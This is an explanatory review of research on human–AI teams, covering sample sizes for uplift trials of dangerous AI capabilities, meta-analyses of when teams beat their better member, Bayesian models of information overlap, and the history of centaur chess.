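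Vaccaro and colleagues think 80 percent power is too low, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They ask for at least 95 percent power, and for lenient corrections when a study tests several outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines* gives more weight to avoiding false alarms. It recommends treating a new claim about an AI's effect as established only if the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, is below 0.005. Either the higher power or the stricter threshold raises the required sample size by about two thirds.

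| Standard | People per group to detect 5% → 10% | People per group to detect 5% → 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% power, p < 0.05 | 430 | 46 |
| 95% power, p < 0.05 | 715 | 76 |
| 80% power, p < 0.005 | 730 | 78 |

Few evaluators recruit on this scale. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed nine public evaluations of models on harmful tasks. Four didn't report how many people took part, and the largest of the others had 100 participants split into four groups.

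Synergy is harder to detect than uplift. Suppose people succeed 5 percent of the time alone, the AI succeeds 70 percent of the time alone, and people with the AI succeed 75 percent of the time. A dozen people per group would very probably be enough to detect the uplift from 5 to 75 percent. Detecting the synergy, the gain from 70 to 75 percent, would take about 590 people with the AI if each attempts one task, even if the researchers run the AI alone so many times that its score is practically exact. They would need fewer people if each attempted many tasks.

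Comparing experts' uplift with novices' also requires a large sample. *Principles and Guidelines* puts it at about four times the sample needed for a simple effect of the same size. This is because each group's uplift is estimated from half of the participants, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one uplift from the other doubles the variance again.

All of these calculations depend on a guess about how well people do without the AI, which can be badly wrong. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) planned a laboratory trial on the assumption that 18.8 percent of novices would complete the main sequence of tasks with the internet and 40.4 percent with language models. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90 percent power. They recruited 153 people, but only 5 of 76 succeeded with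 the internet and 4 of 77 with the models. From the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a rise to about 12 percent. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilot studies. They also recorded how far each participant got through the steps of each task, which yields more information per person than a pass or a fail.

### What a null result rules out

A trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. An equivalence test can show whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. Before the trial, the researchers choose the largest effect they would ignore, such as a doubling or halving of success. Afterward, they run two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the AI at least doubles success and one of the hypothesis that it cuts success by at least half. If they can reject both, they conclude that the true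 effect lies between the two limits.

In Hong and colleagues' trial, the best estimate of U was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The whole interval lies between one fifth and five, so the data rule out the fivefold rise that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, but not a doubling. The test uses a slightly narrower 90 percent interval, but that would still extend past 2. The trial therefore gives no reassurance to someone who had decided beforehand that a doubling would be dangerous.

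For safety, usually only the upper limit on how much the AI raises the success rate matters. If 5 percent of people succeed without the AI and the AI makes no difference, a study with about 235 people per group has an 80 percent chance of ruling out a rise to 10 percent.

Equivalence tests can also support a finding of substitution. A score for HA that doesn't differ significantly from A is weak evidence of relaying if the study had 20 participants. It is better to decide beforehand how many points people would have to add for their contribution to matter, and then test whether the data rule out a contribution that large.

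### Unequal conditions and stand-in tasks

Randomising participants doesn't ensure that the two groups work under the same conditions. If only the AI group receives training or a better-designed screen, the trial measures the effects of those as well. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a control interface with the same layout and the AI features switched off. It also recommends logging working time, since people may try harder when they have a new tool. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to groups, so the training couldn't favour either group.

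Studies of dangerous abilities must use proxy tasks, because researchers cannot ethically ask participants to carry out an attack. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing each task by 18 features, such as its complexity, the knowledge it requires and how easily others could detect it, then using these features to calculate how similar a safe proxy is to the task of concern. Researchers would then check whether uplift on proxies predicts uplift on the tasks they represent, and trust only proxies above a certain similarity.

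The numbers so far are only illustrative. In the worked example, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88 percent probability that the proxy is valid. With the same assumed coefficients, a proxy with no similarity would still get 68 percent. The standard for validity is also low. It is a correlation of 0.25, so uplift on the proxy explains about 6 percent of the variation in uplift on the real task. Elsewhere in the paper, the suggested standard is 25 percent. The check also requires measurements on the real tasks, which the proxies are meant to avoid. In practice, researchers would have to validate the method on pairs of harmless tasks and hope that it carries over to the real ones.

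A proxy can also change what the AI and the people using it each contribute. A model may be able to give all of a harmless procedure because textbooks describe it, but only fragments of the dangerous one. The AI could then replace people's skill on the proxy but depend on it in the real task, even if U were the same for both.

### Physical tasks

A language model can't do physical lab work on its own, so Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial has no AI-alone condition. Setting A to zero would make the human the better member in every case, so S would equal U. Any uplift would then count as synergy, even if the person only followed the model's instructions.

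One remedy is to split the task. The AI does the written part alone, choosing materials and setting out the steps, and experts mark its plan. Another is to add an arm in which participants receive the AI's complete instructions in advance and can't ask it anything. If they do as well as people who can converse with it, the conversation added nothing, and people contributed only the manual work. A third is to have trained technicians follow the AI's instructions exactly. If they succeed where novices with the same instructions fail, the instructions were good enough and the novices lacked manual skill.

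These arms would also clarify what might replace people next. If people contribute only manual work, a robot could replace them. Replacing their judgement about what they see in the dish would require a better model as well.

### New models and the cost of keeping up

OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, and the researchers gave participants access to both, so the trial's result is an average over a changing set of models. *Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to fix the model version so that everyone receives the same treatment, but that version may be out of date before the results appear. Researchers could easily repeat an AI-alone condition for each version, provided they recorded who used which model and when.

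Luca Righetti of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, helped run the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of the leading biology benchmarks, and took four people more than a year. Righetti thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run such studies well. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial is straightforward. Studies of expert teams will be harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success in novel research is hard to define. Righetti also warns that a trial can understate what a model makes possible, because many participants are slow to learn how to use it and outside developers may need months to build good tools around it.

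Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose to predict uplift from benchmark scores, which are cheap to obtain:

U ≈ β₁·BM₁ + β₂·BM₂ + … + βₙ·BMₙ

Each BM is a model's score on a public benchmark, and each β is a weight estimated from past trials. Developers would run a new human trial only as a spot check or when the forecast crossed a preset limit.

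There is little data so far for estimating the weights. Only five of the nine evaluations in Vaccaro and colleagues' review give any uplift ratio, and their tasks differ. Chang and colleagues provide an indirect test within one benchmark. The AI's score on a question correlated at only about 0.27 with how much people improved on it when they had the AI. Even a model that used both the human score and the AI score predicted the score of people using the AI with a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.63. Averages over many questions may be easier to predict than single questions, so these results don't rule out the idea. But a developer who wanted to separate substitution from complementarity would have to forecast both HA and A and compare them.

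A convincing validation would fix the weights using older models, publish a forecast for a new model, and then run the trial. The forecasts would have to be accurate several times, including for models that score higher than any used to fit the weights, because those are the models people worry about. Benchmarks on which every model scores near the maximum would be useless as predictors.

Righetti suggests running trials about every six months to check the benchmark tests developers use in between. These trials would also supply such comparisons. This works only if the developer can tighten a model's safeguards when a later trial finds more uplift than expected. A company can do that while it controls access to the model, but can't take back a model it has released for anyone to download.

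## Why a team can do worse than its better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments with all three conditions, from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The experiments measured different outcomes, from accuracy to writing quality, so the meta-analysis puts the results on a common scale called Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, which gave 370 effect sizes.

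| People with the AI compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in tasks of deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in tasks of creating | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

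Decision tasks involved choosing from a fixed set of options, and creative tasks involved producing something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 effect sizes came from creative tasks, too few to establish that teams doing them beat their better member. These teams still did significantly better than teams that made decisions. Results depended more on which member was better alone than on the type of task, and they varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular team.

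### Fake reviews and birds

One set of experiments in the sample covered several tasks using the same design, interface and participant pool, with an AI that was equally accurate on each task. Two of the tasks had very different results.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI | U | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 1.11 | 1.11 |

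Anyone who wanted to catch fake hotel reviews should have used the AI alone, because it was more accurate than people working with it. Without the AI-alone condition, the hotel reviews would look like a greater success than the birds, because the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points on the reviews and by only 9 on the birds.

The difference comes from how people settled disagreements with the AI. Suppose people's errors and the AI's were unrelated. In 100 hotel reviews, both would be right about 40 and both wrong about 12. They would disagree about the other 48, and the AI would be right about 33 of those. To get 69 right in total, people must have settled 29 of the 48 correctly, fewer than if they had always sided with the AI. On the same assumption, people and the AI would disagree about 36 of 100 birds. People would have settled 31 of those correctly, compared with 22 if they had always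 kept their own answer.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. There may also be a simpler reason. People made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems in the sample. If they tend to keep their own answers, the team starts from the person's score, which is the higher of the two only when the person is the better member.

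Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this into an exact condition for yes-or-no decisions. If the shared answer stands whenever the person and the AI agree, the team beats both members if and only if, when the two disagree, people are right more often than wrong both when they keep their own answer and when they switch to the AI's.

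They checked the condition in seven studies of clinicians, and the team beat both members in three. In one of the other four, radiologists classified knee scans with 76 percent accuracy alone and 77 percent with an AI that was 80 percent accurate on its own. The radiologists disagreed with the AI in 507 readings. They kept their own answer in 440 and were right in only 202 of those. They switched to the AI's answer in the other 67 and were right in 46. In total, they were right in 248 of the disagreements, but would have been right in 284 if they had always followed the AI.

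Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI wears down people's readiness to correct it. Their own counts suggest something else. In all four failures, the clinicians kept their own answer in more than two thirds of disagreements, and most of the errors they made in settling disagreements came from rejecting good advice. (All four used a simulated AI, so clinicians might treat a real one differently.)

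### Does newer AI change the result?

Most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were older than today's chatbots, and many could only offer a prediction for a person to accept or reject. Teams showed some sign of improving. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

The later evidence doesn't continue that trend. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find, read and code experiments on generative AI. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier sample. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better member (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out experiments with unusual results brings the second figure to −0.20, still clearly below zero.

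That second figure is based on much less data. Of 451 experiments that compared people with and without AI, only 54 also allowed a comparison between the team and its better member, because the rest didn't report the AI's score alone. Researchers who measure that score may also study different tasks from those who don't. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind the current ones.

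Teams in which people and the AI handled different parts of a task did better against both baselines. This result is exploratory, since those experiments may have differed in other ways, but it makes sense because dividing the work leaves fewer disagreements to settle.

### What a second opinion is worth

Settling disagreements well is hard because the right choice depends on what each side has to go on. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build a model around this. In their notation, H and A stand for the information that the person and the AI have, rather than for their scores. The value of any signal S is the amount by which it could reduce the average loss if someone used it perfectly:

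v(S) = (lowest average loss without S) − (lowest average loss with S)

Someone who already has H cares about what the AI adds to it, which is the marginal value:

v(A|H) = v(H, A) − v(H)

Their example is a disease that affects 0.1 percent of people. A doctor and an AI each flag 70 percent of the sick and 1 percent of the healthy, using separate evidence. Among 100,000 people, the doctor flags 70 of the 100 who are sick and 999 who are healthy. A patient flagged by the doctor therefore has only a 6.5 percent chance of being ill, as does a patient flagged by the AI. But 49 sick people and only about 10 healthy people get both flags, so a patient with both has an 83.1 percent chance of being ill.

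Suppose doctors treat a patient only if the disease is more likely than not. With flags from only one source, they treat nobody and miss all 100 cases, as they would with no information, so v(H) and v(A) are both zero. With flags from both, they treat 59 people and make 61 errors, missing 51 sick patients and treating 10 healthy ones. The AI's marginal value is therefore 39 fewer errors, even though it would have appeared worthless for this decision if tested alone. Conversely, an AI that reads X-rays as well as a specialist may be valuable to a nurse but add almost nothing for the specialist. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of marginal to standalone value can be any number from zero upwards.

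People don't always use a signal perfectly, so the realised gain is smaller:

gain from the AI = v(A|H) − cost of misuse

The loss from misuse is how much more the person loses than they would with the best possible use of both signals. For squared error and some related measures, the theorem shows that it equals the average distance between the person's decision and the best one, in those same units. If this loss exceeds the marginal value, people do worse with the AI than without it.

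### Overlap and double-counting

The 83.1 percent figure depends on the doctor and the AI using separate evidence. Suppose both rely on the same blood test and flag the same patients. The second flag then adds no information, and a patient with two flags still has a 6.5 percent chance of being ill. A doctor who assumes the flags are independent will put that chance at 83.1 percent and treat all 1,069 flagged patients, 999 of whom are healthy. Errors rise from 100 to 1,029. The AI's marginal value here is zero, and misusing it adds 929 errors.

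Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating related sources as if they were independent. It is easy to make because agreement between two sources feels like confirmation. As evidence that it happens, Amin and colleagues cite experiments on how people form beliefs and an experiment with radiologists.

To see how much harm it does, they imagine a pool of small, equally informative pieces of evidence, called cues. The person has some of these cues and the AI has some. Information overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has.

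Take a person with 100 cues who has to estimate some quantity. The average squared error is 1 with no cues and 0.5 with the person's 100. Two thirds of the AI's cues are ones the person already has. The model then gives these average errors, where lower is better:

| The AI's cues | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, ignoring overlap | Person with AI, best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
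| 90 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 120 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.469 | 0.438 |

With 30 cues, the AI adds so little new information that double-counting outweighs it, and the person would do better alone. With 90, the person does better with the AI than either does alone. With 120, the person still benefits from the AI but does worse than the AI would alone. The marginal value in the last row is 0.0625, and misuse removes half of it.

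### Good enough to help, good enough to replace

The figures in the table come from short formulas. Let τ₀, τ_H and τ_A be the precision (one divided by the variance) of what everyone knows beforehand, of the person's signal and of the AI's. In the example, τ₀ is 1 and every 100 cues add 1. The loss is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the person alone and 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the AI alone. For a person who uses the AI but ignores overlap, it is:

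1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term would be the whole loss if the signals really were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Setting this loss equal to the person's loss alone gives the augmentation threshold, the capability above which the AI starts to help:

τ_aug = (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

If overlap is below one half, this threshold is negative, and even a very weak AI helps. With an overlap of two thirds, the AI in the example needs more than 67 cues to help. Setting the team's loss equal to the AI's gives the automation threshold, about 111 cues in the example, above which the AI does better without the person. Complementarity exists only between the two thresholds, where the AI is good enough to help but not good enough to replace the person.

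More overlap raises the first threshold and lowers the second. They meet at:

λ = 1/2 + τ_H / (2(τ₀ + τ_H))

This is 0.75 in the example. At any higher overlap, the AI makes the team worse than the human alone until it is good enough to do better by itself, so there is no level of capability at which the two should work together. At an overlap of 45 percent, the AI helps from the first cue and doesn't outperform the team until it has about 155 cues.

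Two AIs with the same solo score can therefore have opposite effects on the same person. A benchmark estimates the AI's capability but does not measure overlap, which depends on who is using the AI.

### Too little trust

The same team has since tested a version of the model on real data in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). This version switches to yes-or-no decisions and adds a measure of trust, which is the weight people give to the AI's information as a fraction of the weight they should give it. The team estimates trust from the ChatBench data on GPT-4o and the weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

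People gave the AI only 0.285 of the proper weight, a large bias that the original model left out. That model centres on a different bias, neglect of overlap. Whether people also neglected overlap is much less certain, because the data contained too little of it to tell.

Distrust can protect people from a weak AI. With full trust, a weak AI harms people who ignore overlap whenever λ is above 0.5. At the level of trust that Kong and colleagues measured, their formula implies that it harms them only when λ is above about 0.86. But the same distrust leads people to make poor use of a strong AI. In a simulation, setting trust to the right level raised accuracy by about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and by almost nothing with Llama.

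Kong and colleagues place GPT-4o past the automation threshold, meaning it does better alone than people do with it. Riedl and Weidmann analyze the same conversations and conclude the opposite, but the comparison depends heavily on how GPT-4o is tested alone.

### Does automation have to win?

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is ultimately unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people's use of it stays the same. If people learned to use it better, automation could come much later. In the last row of the table, a person who allowed for overlap correctly would have an error of 0.438, lower than the AI's 0.455. Such a person would keep beating the AI until it had 150 cues, which would include all 100 of the person's own and leave them nothing to add. In this example, then, learning raises the automation threshold from 111 cues to 150 but does not prevent automation.

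The conclusion also requires that the AI can access most of what the person knows. Amin and colleagues allow for cues it can't access, such as things a doctor notices in the room. Suppose 30 of the person's 100 cues are of this kind. If overlap is still two thirds, only 105 cues are available to the AI, so it can't reach 111. The team then stays ahead even if people never stop double-counting, unless new sensors or better records give the AI access to more cues.

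The argument for eventual automation is strong for work in which everything relevant is already in text or data, and much weaker for work that depends on being present. Amin and colleagues say that overlap can shift when an AI gains new kinds of input or when people change how they work. Their claim that overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves assumes that better models draw at random on more of the same pool.

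### No free lunch

Learning to combine two opinions takes more than knowing how reliable each one is. Imagine a doctor and an AI who each give a probability that a patient has some condition. Both are calibrated, so that among the patients to whom either gives 90 percent, 90 percent really have it. Here are 35 patients:

| Patients | Doctor's probability | AI's probability | Has the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
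| 27 | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | No |
| 3 | 40% | 90% | No |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | Yes |

Each of them is right about 30 patients. Together they would be right about only 27 if they followed whoever was more confident, a sensible-looking rule that gets all six disagreements wrong. Averaging the two probabilities does no better.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that if a fixed rule for turning the members' calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no is never less accurate than the worst member in any possible situation, it must follow the same member every time. The only exception is when another member is completely certain, since a calibrated forecaster who says 100 percent can't be wrong. Being 95 percent sure isn't enough, because that figure may no longer hold once we know that the other member disagrees.

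The theorem covers yes-or-no questions scored by the number of right answers. Because it concerns the worst case, it shows only that each rule fails somewhere, and a rule could still work well in most hospitals. It also assumes the rule uses only the probabilities, while a real doctor can look at the patient again.

Peng and colleagues identify two ways to avoid this problem. The members' predictions can be independent, which nobody can guarantee for a person and an AI, or the team can have data on which outcomes occur with each combination of the members' predictions. Anyone with a record of the 35 patients would see that the correct answer is no whenever the doctor and the AI disagree, and could get 33 right.

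### Do people learn?

Most experiments give people no chance to build such a record. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical study, participants did about 30 tasks in one session, without practice, and were never told whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with that feedback.

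The team's g against its better member was 0.12 where people got feedback and −0.17 where they didn't. The interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.69. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. In those cases, g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive to someone who never finds out it was wrong. But no study assigned feedback at random, so something else about those experiments could account for the pattern.

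In the three studies where Berger and colleagues could follow learning from task to task, people gradually came to agree with the better-performing AI if they had informative signals to learn from. Agreeing with the AI more often helps the team, but only up to the AI's own score. For the team to score higher than the AI, people have to learn which of its answers to reject.

Learning the task, as distinct from learning to use the AI, can make the AI less useful. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who checked facts without help improved from 75.1 to 82.7 percent accuracy between the first and third waves of experiments. By the third wave, the form of AI assistance that had previously worked best gave no significant benefit. Amin and colleagues' model predicts this, because the marginal value of an AI falls as the person's own information improves.

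An AI can also affect how much people learn from it. Noti and Donahue (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, model an algorithm that chooses which features of a case a person should consider. It can choose the most informative features, which the person may at first misjudge, or features the person already understands. Choosing the informative ones lowers accuracy at first but raises it later, so the best choice depends on how far ahead the algorithm's designers look. A short trial would favour an algorithm that chooses features people already understand, even though it teaches them nothing.

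### When an update makes the team worse

What people learn about an AI's mistakes can become outdated when the developer replaces the AI. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with a game in which online workers labelled 150 objects as defective or not. For each object, a worker could accept the AI's label or have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. The AI was right 80 percent of the time, so accepting every label also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to notice where the AI went wrong, for instance on blue squares.

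Halfway through the experiment, some workers switched to a new AI that was right 85 percent of the time. Their earnings improved if it made no new kinds of mistake. If it made mistakes on different objects than the old AI had, they did worse than workers who still had the old AI, because they kept trusting the AI where it had become unreliable. Their performance stabilized once they learned where the new AI failed.

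Ordinary retraining can substantially change which cases a model gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues trained a simple model to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was clearly better overall, but it got right only 40 percent of the cases that the first had got right. Penalising new errors during training reduced their number. At first this lowered accuracy only slightly, but accuracy fell further when the second version had to get right every case the first had got right.

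Today's chatbots are far more capable than these classifiers, and they change faster than most people could relearn them. A trial that gives experienced users a new model may therefore record a drop in scores that would disappear after a few weeks of practice. To tell a temporary drop from a lasting one, researchers would have to keep the trial running, with feedback, until scores stopped changing.

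## Chess: human and engine teams as engines improved

Since the late 1990s, people have played chess in teams with engines, programs that evaluate positions and recommend moves. Over that time, engines went from about the level of the world champion to far beyond it, so chess is a good place to see how long a team of a person and an AI can keep outperforming the AI alone. Players call a team of a person and an engine a centaur.

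### Advanced Chess and freestyle

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in May 1997. He responded with Advanced Chess, in which each player consults an engine during the game but chooses the moves. Kasparov wrote in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the idea was to create the highest level of chess ever played. In the first match, in June 1998, he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, with both players using the engine Fritz 5. Neither played without the engine and Fritz didn't play by itself, so the match had only a human-with-AI condition.

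A 2005 tournament on the website Playchess came closer to a full comparison. People and computers could enter in any combination, a format known as freestyle. By Kasparov's account, grandmasters (holders of the highest title in chess) with laptops easily beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, but two American amateurs with three computers won the tournament. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at getting the computers to look very deeply into positions. In his summary, "weak human + machine + better process" beat a strong computer alone, and also beat a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

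One tournament, which any of several good teams might have won, is weak evidence for that conclusion. The amateurs' skill also looks like elicitation. They decided what the engines should examine and for how long. This improved the result at the time, but a better program could later do much of it itself.

Better evidence that chess strength mattered little comes from Sebastian Krakowski, Johannes Luger and Sebastian Raisch, who compared players' results in ordinary tournaments with the same players' results as centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that they found no correspondence between the two. We would expect this if engines had already replaced human chess skill, and the people who still helped did so through some other skill, such as configuring the machine.

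### What engines achieved alone

The 2005 event was the first of eight in a series that ran until 2008. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, won two of the events. Zorchamp, an entry that used the engine Hydra, won the second event. Shoresh and Loewenstein write that a centaur consistently took first place, but if Hydra's operators didn't help choose its moves, an engine alone won the second event.

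Counting winners is a crude test, because if most entries were human-engine teams, such a team would usually win even if the people added nothing. A direct match between a team and an engine is more informative. In 2005, Arno Nickel, a grandmaster of correspondence chess, played Hydra with the help of engines, winning two games and drawing the third. Three games is a small sample, but Hydra was the strongest chess computer of its time.

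By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others saw little advantage left in adding a person to an engine. In 2017 Kasparov still said that a team with the right operator could beat the best computer. That year an engine called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best human-engine team came third. This too is only one event, so it supports at most the conclusion that by about 2017, people added too little at freestyle speeds for teams to win reliably.

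### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have much longer to think, typically 50 days for every ten moves, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. Its championships have no engine-alone entries. But the players have access to similar engines, so if some regularly beat others, the difference must come largely from hardware or from what the people do. Such differences in results have almost disappeared.

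Edwards (2023) recalls in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship in the 1960s with 12 more wins than losses. Decisive games were still common well into the engine era. In ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*, which began in 2009, the last-placed player lost five games on the board and three by default. Edwards became the 32nd champion in 2022 with no losses and two wins, one of which came from a clerical error.

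No game in the next final was won on the board. Tani's (2025) *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* lists 126 draws and 10 wins, all 10 awarded because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died suddenly. The ten opponents whose games with him were unfinished each received a win, and they shared the title. The other six had already drawn with him and did not share the title.

The 34th final, with 15 players, was 54 percent complete in August 2026, and Tani (2026) says in the next annual report that every finished game was a draw. Across the two finals, about 180 games have ended on the board without a win. Nickel (2025) says in *Not all draws are the same* that around 98 percent of games are drawn in many other tournaments.

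Edwards blames engines based on neural networks, which took over in roughly the two years before his article. Before that, he says, a hard-working person could still find things that engines missed. In a 2017 game against the Russian correspondence champion, Evgeny Lobanov, Edwards played a new twelfth move that seems at first to lose a piece. He calls the idea human-inspired and computer-confirmed. That describes complementarity well, because the person proposed a move the engine would have passed over, and the engine confirmed that it worked.

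This is the winner's own account of a game picked because it went well. Someone could check it by giving the engines of 2017 the same position and as much time as Edwards spent, and seeing whether they find the move by themselves.

If Edwards is right, people stopped making a visible difference in correspondence chess around 2021 or 2022, a few years later than in freestyle. The longer thinking time may explain the delay, but it's hard to be sure without an engine-alone condition for comparison.

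### What a draw can hide

Chess is probably a draw when neither side makes a serious mistake, even if one side is much better. A person could therefore improve the engine's moves in every game without changing the score, so the draws alone don't prove that people add nothing.

Edwards gives an example from his own championship. Against Sergey Osipov, he manoeuvred slowly to force one of Black's pawns to advance three squares. The first square took 37 moves. Edwards believed he could force the second, but only by making more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. The game was drawn, so the result doesn't show whether he saw further than the engines. Edwards thinks such long plans may be the main hope left for people.

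Other draws look less like hidden effort. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Jouni (2023) joked that 17 versions of the engine Stockfish were playing, and posted a 15-move game between two of the eventual champions. Another contributor, Uri Blass, pointed out that players can draw with moves that Stockfish doesn't suggest but doesn't rate as mistakes. People may therefore still be choosing many of the moves, but their choices don't change who wins.

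Organisers have tried several ways of separating the players. One ICCF (2025) tie-break rewards whoever better predicts the opponent's moves. If both players consult the same engine, this mostly tests how well they know how that engine tends to play. Nickel describes a tournament, started in November 2025, that tests a finer scoring system devised by Venceslav Rutar. When a game is drawn, a player who is ahead in material gets 3 points and the opponent gets 1. If material is equal, each gets 2. This could reveal smaller differences in play, but it also gives players a new goal, and a material lead isn't always an advantage.

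A more promising trial starts games from unequal positions, using openings from the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), where engines play each other without people. Bokar (2025) announced the trial in *Exciting New ICCF & TCEC Collaboration* as a way to make games more engaging. Harvey Williamson, one of the competitors, wrote in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025) that 99 percent of the games would not be draws.

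Even if he is right, more wins wouldn't show that people are contributing, since the engines at TCEC also win games from these openings. In ICCF's *Unbalanced Openings Test Tournament 1 Section B*, seven players contest 42 games, two for each pair. If both players in a pair win from the better side, they are still level. A player who wins from the better side and draws from the worse one has outscored the opponent, but a faster computer might be the reason. To find out what the person added, the organisers would have to enter an engine alone, with the same hardware and the same 50 days for ten moves.

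### A simulated centaur

Shoresh and Loewenstein avoided the problem of draws by building teams out of programs weak enough to lose. Maia, the stand-in for a person, is a network trained only on human games and plays at a strong amateur level. Its partner, Leela, learned only by playing against itself. When both programs chose the same move, the team played it. Otherwise, a "manager" picked one of the two moves. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, scoring 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw.

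The table gives the average scores when Maia and Leela were about equally strong. Since Maia was slightly better, dividing by its score gives the synergy ratio, S.

| Who chooses the move | Score | S |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 | – |
| Maia alone | 0.400 | – |
| A strong version of Stockfish, at its best | 0.501 | 1.25 |
| A network trained to tell when each partner does better | 0.544 | 1.36 |
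| An "oracle" that can simulate the opponent's replies | 0.799 | 2.00 |

The trained network beat the chess expert, although it saw only the position and not the two proposed moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the expert's knowledge works against it, because it rates each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when the weaker partners have to continue from there. This fits Kasparov's view that a good process can matter more than strength. The result doesn't show that a manager needs no chess knowledge, because the trained network had learned some, such as paying attention to pieces under attack.

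The expert's result also shows the limits of calling this synergy. Stockfish at its deepest setting would have scored 0.942 by playing its own moves, so anyone with such an expert would do better to let it play without the team.

The benefit shrank as Leela's advantage over Maia grew. The expert and the trained network both beat Leela alone in the most evenly matched of three further teams, but neither did in the other two. The oracle still made large gains in those two teams, although it rarely chose Maia's moves. A much weaker partner may therefore offer a few valuable moves without anyone being able to tell which they are. None of the 15 features of a position that Shoresh and Loewenstein tried helped much in deciding which partner to trust, although older research had found people better at strategy and machines at tactics.

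The oracle's score probably overstates the human side's contribution. The oracle selects moves using the opponent's future replies, so it could gain from choosing between almost any two reasonable moves. Pairing two versions of Leela would show how much of the gain depends on having a human-like partner. The experiment also involved no real people, and Maia and Leela both played without looking ahead, so they were far weaker than the engines correspondence players use.

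Strong engines still misjudge some positions that people can reason out, and researchers have found strategies that beat a superhuman Go program but lose easily to people. So people may still have something to contribute. For this to matter in a tournament, though, such a position has to come up, and the person has to recognise it and be right to overrule the engine.

### How long teams might keep winning elsewhere

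Chess supports the argument that complementarity is temporary. Jason Collins's review *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* describes Kasparov's timeline, in which machines were better than all but the top 5 percent of players by 1977 and the contest at the very top was brief. Evidence from freestyle chess suggests that a person could improve on the best engine for at most about 20 years after Deep Blue's victory. Amin and colleagues' model predicts this order, with automation following augmentation. Edwards expects accounting, medicine and law to come under stress within a decade.

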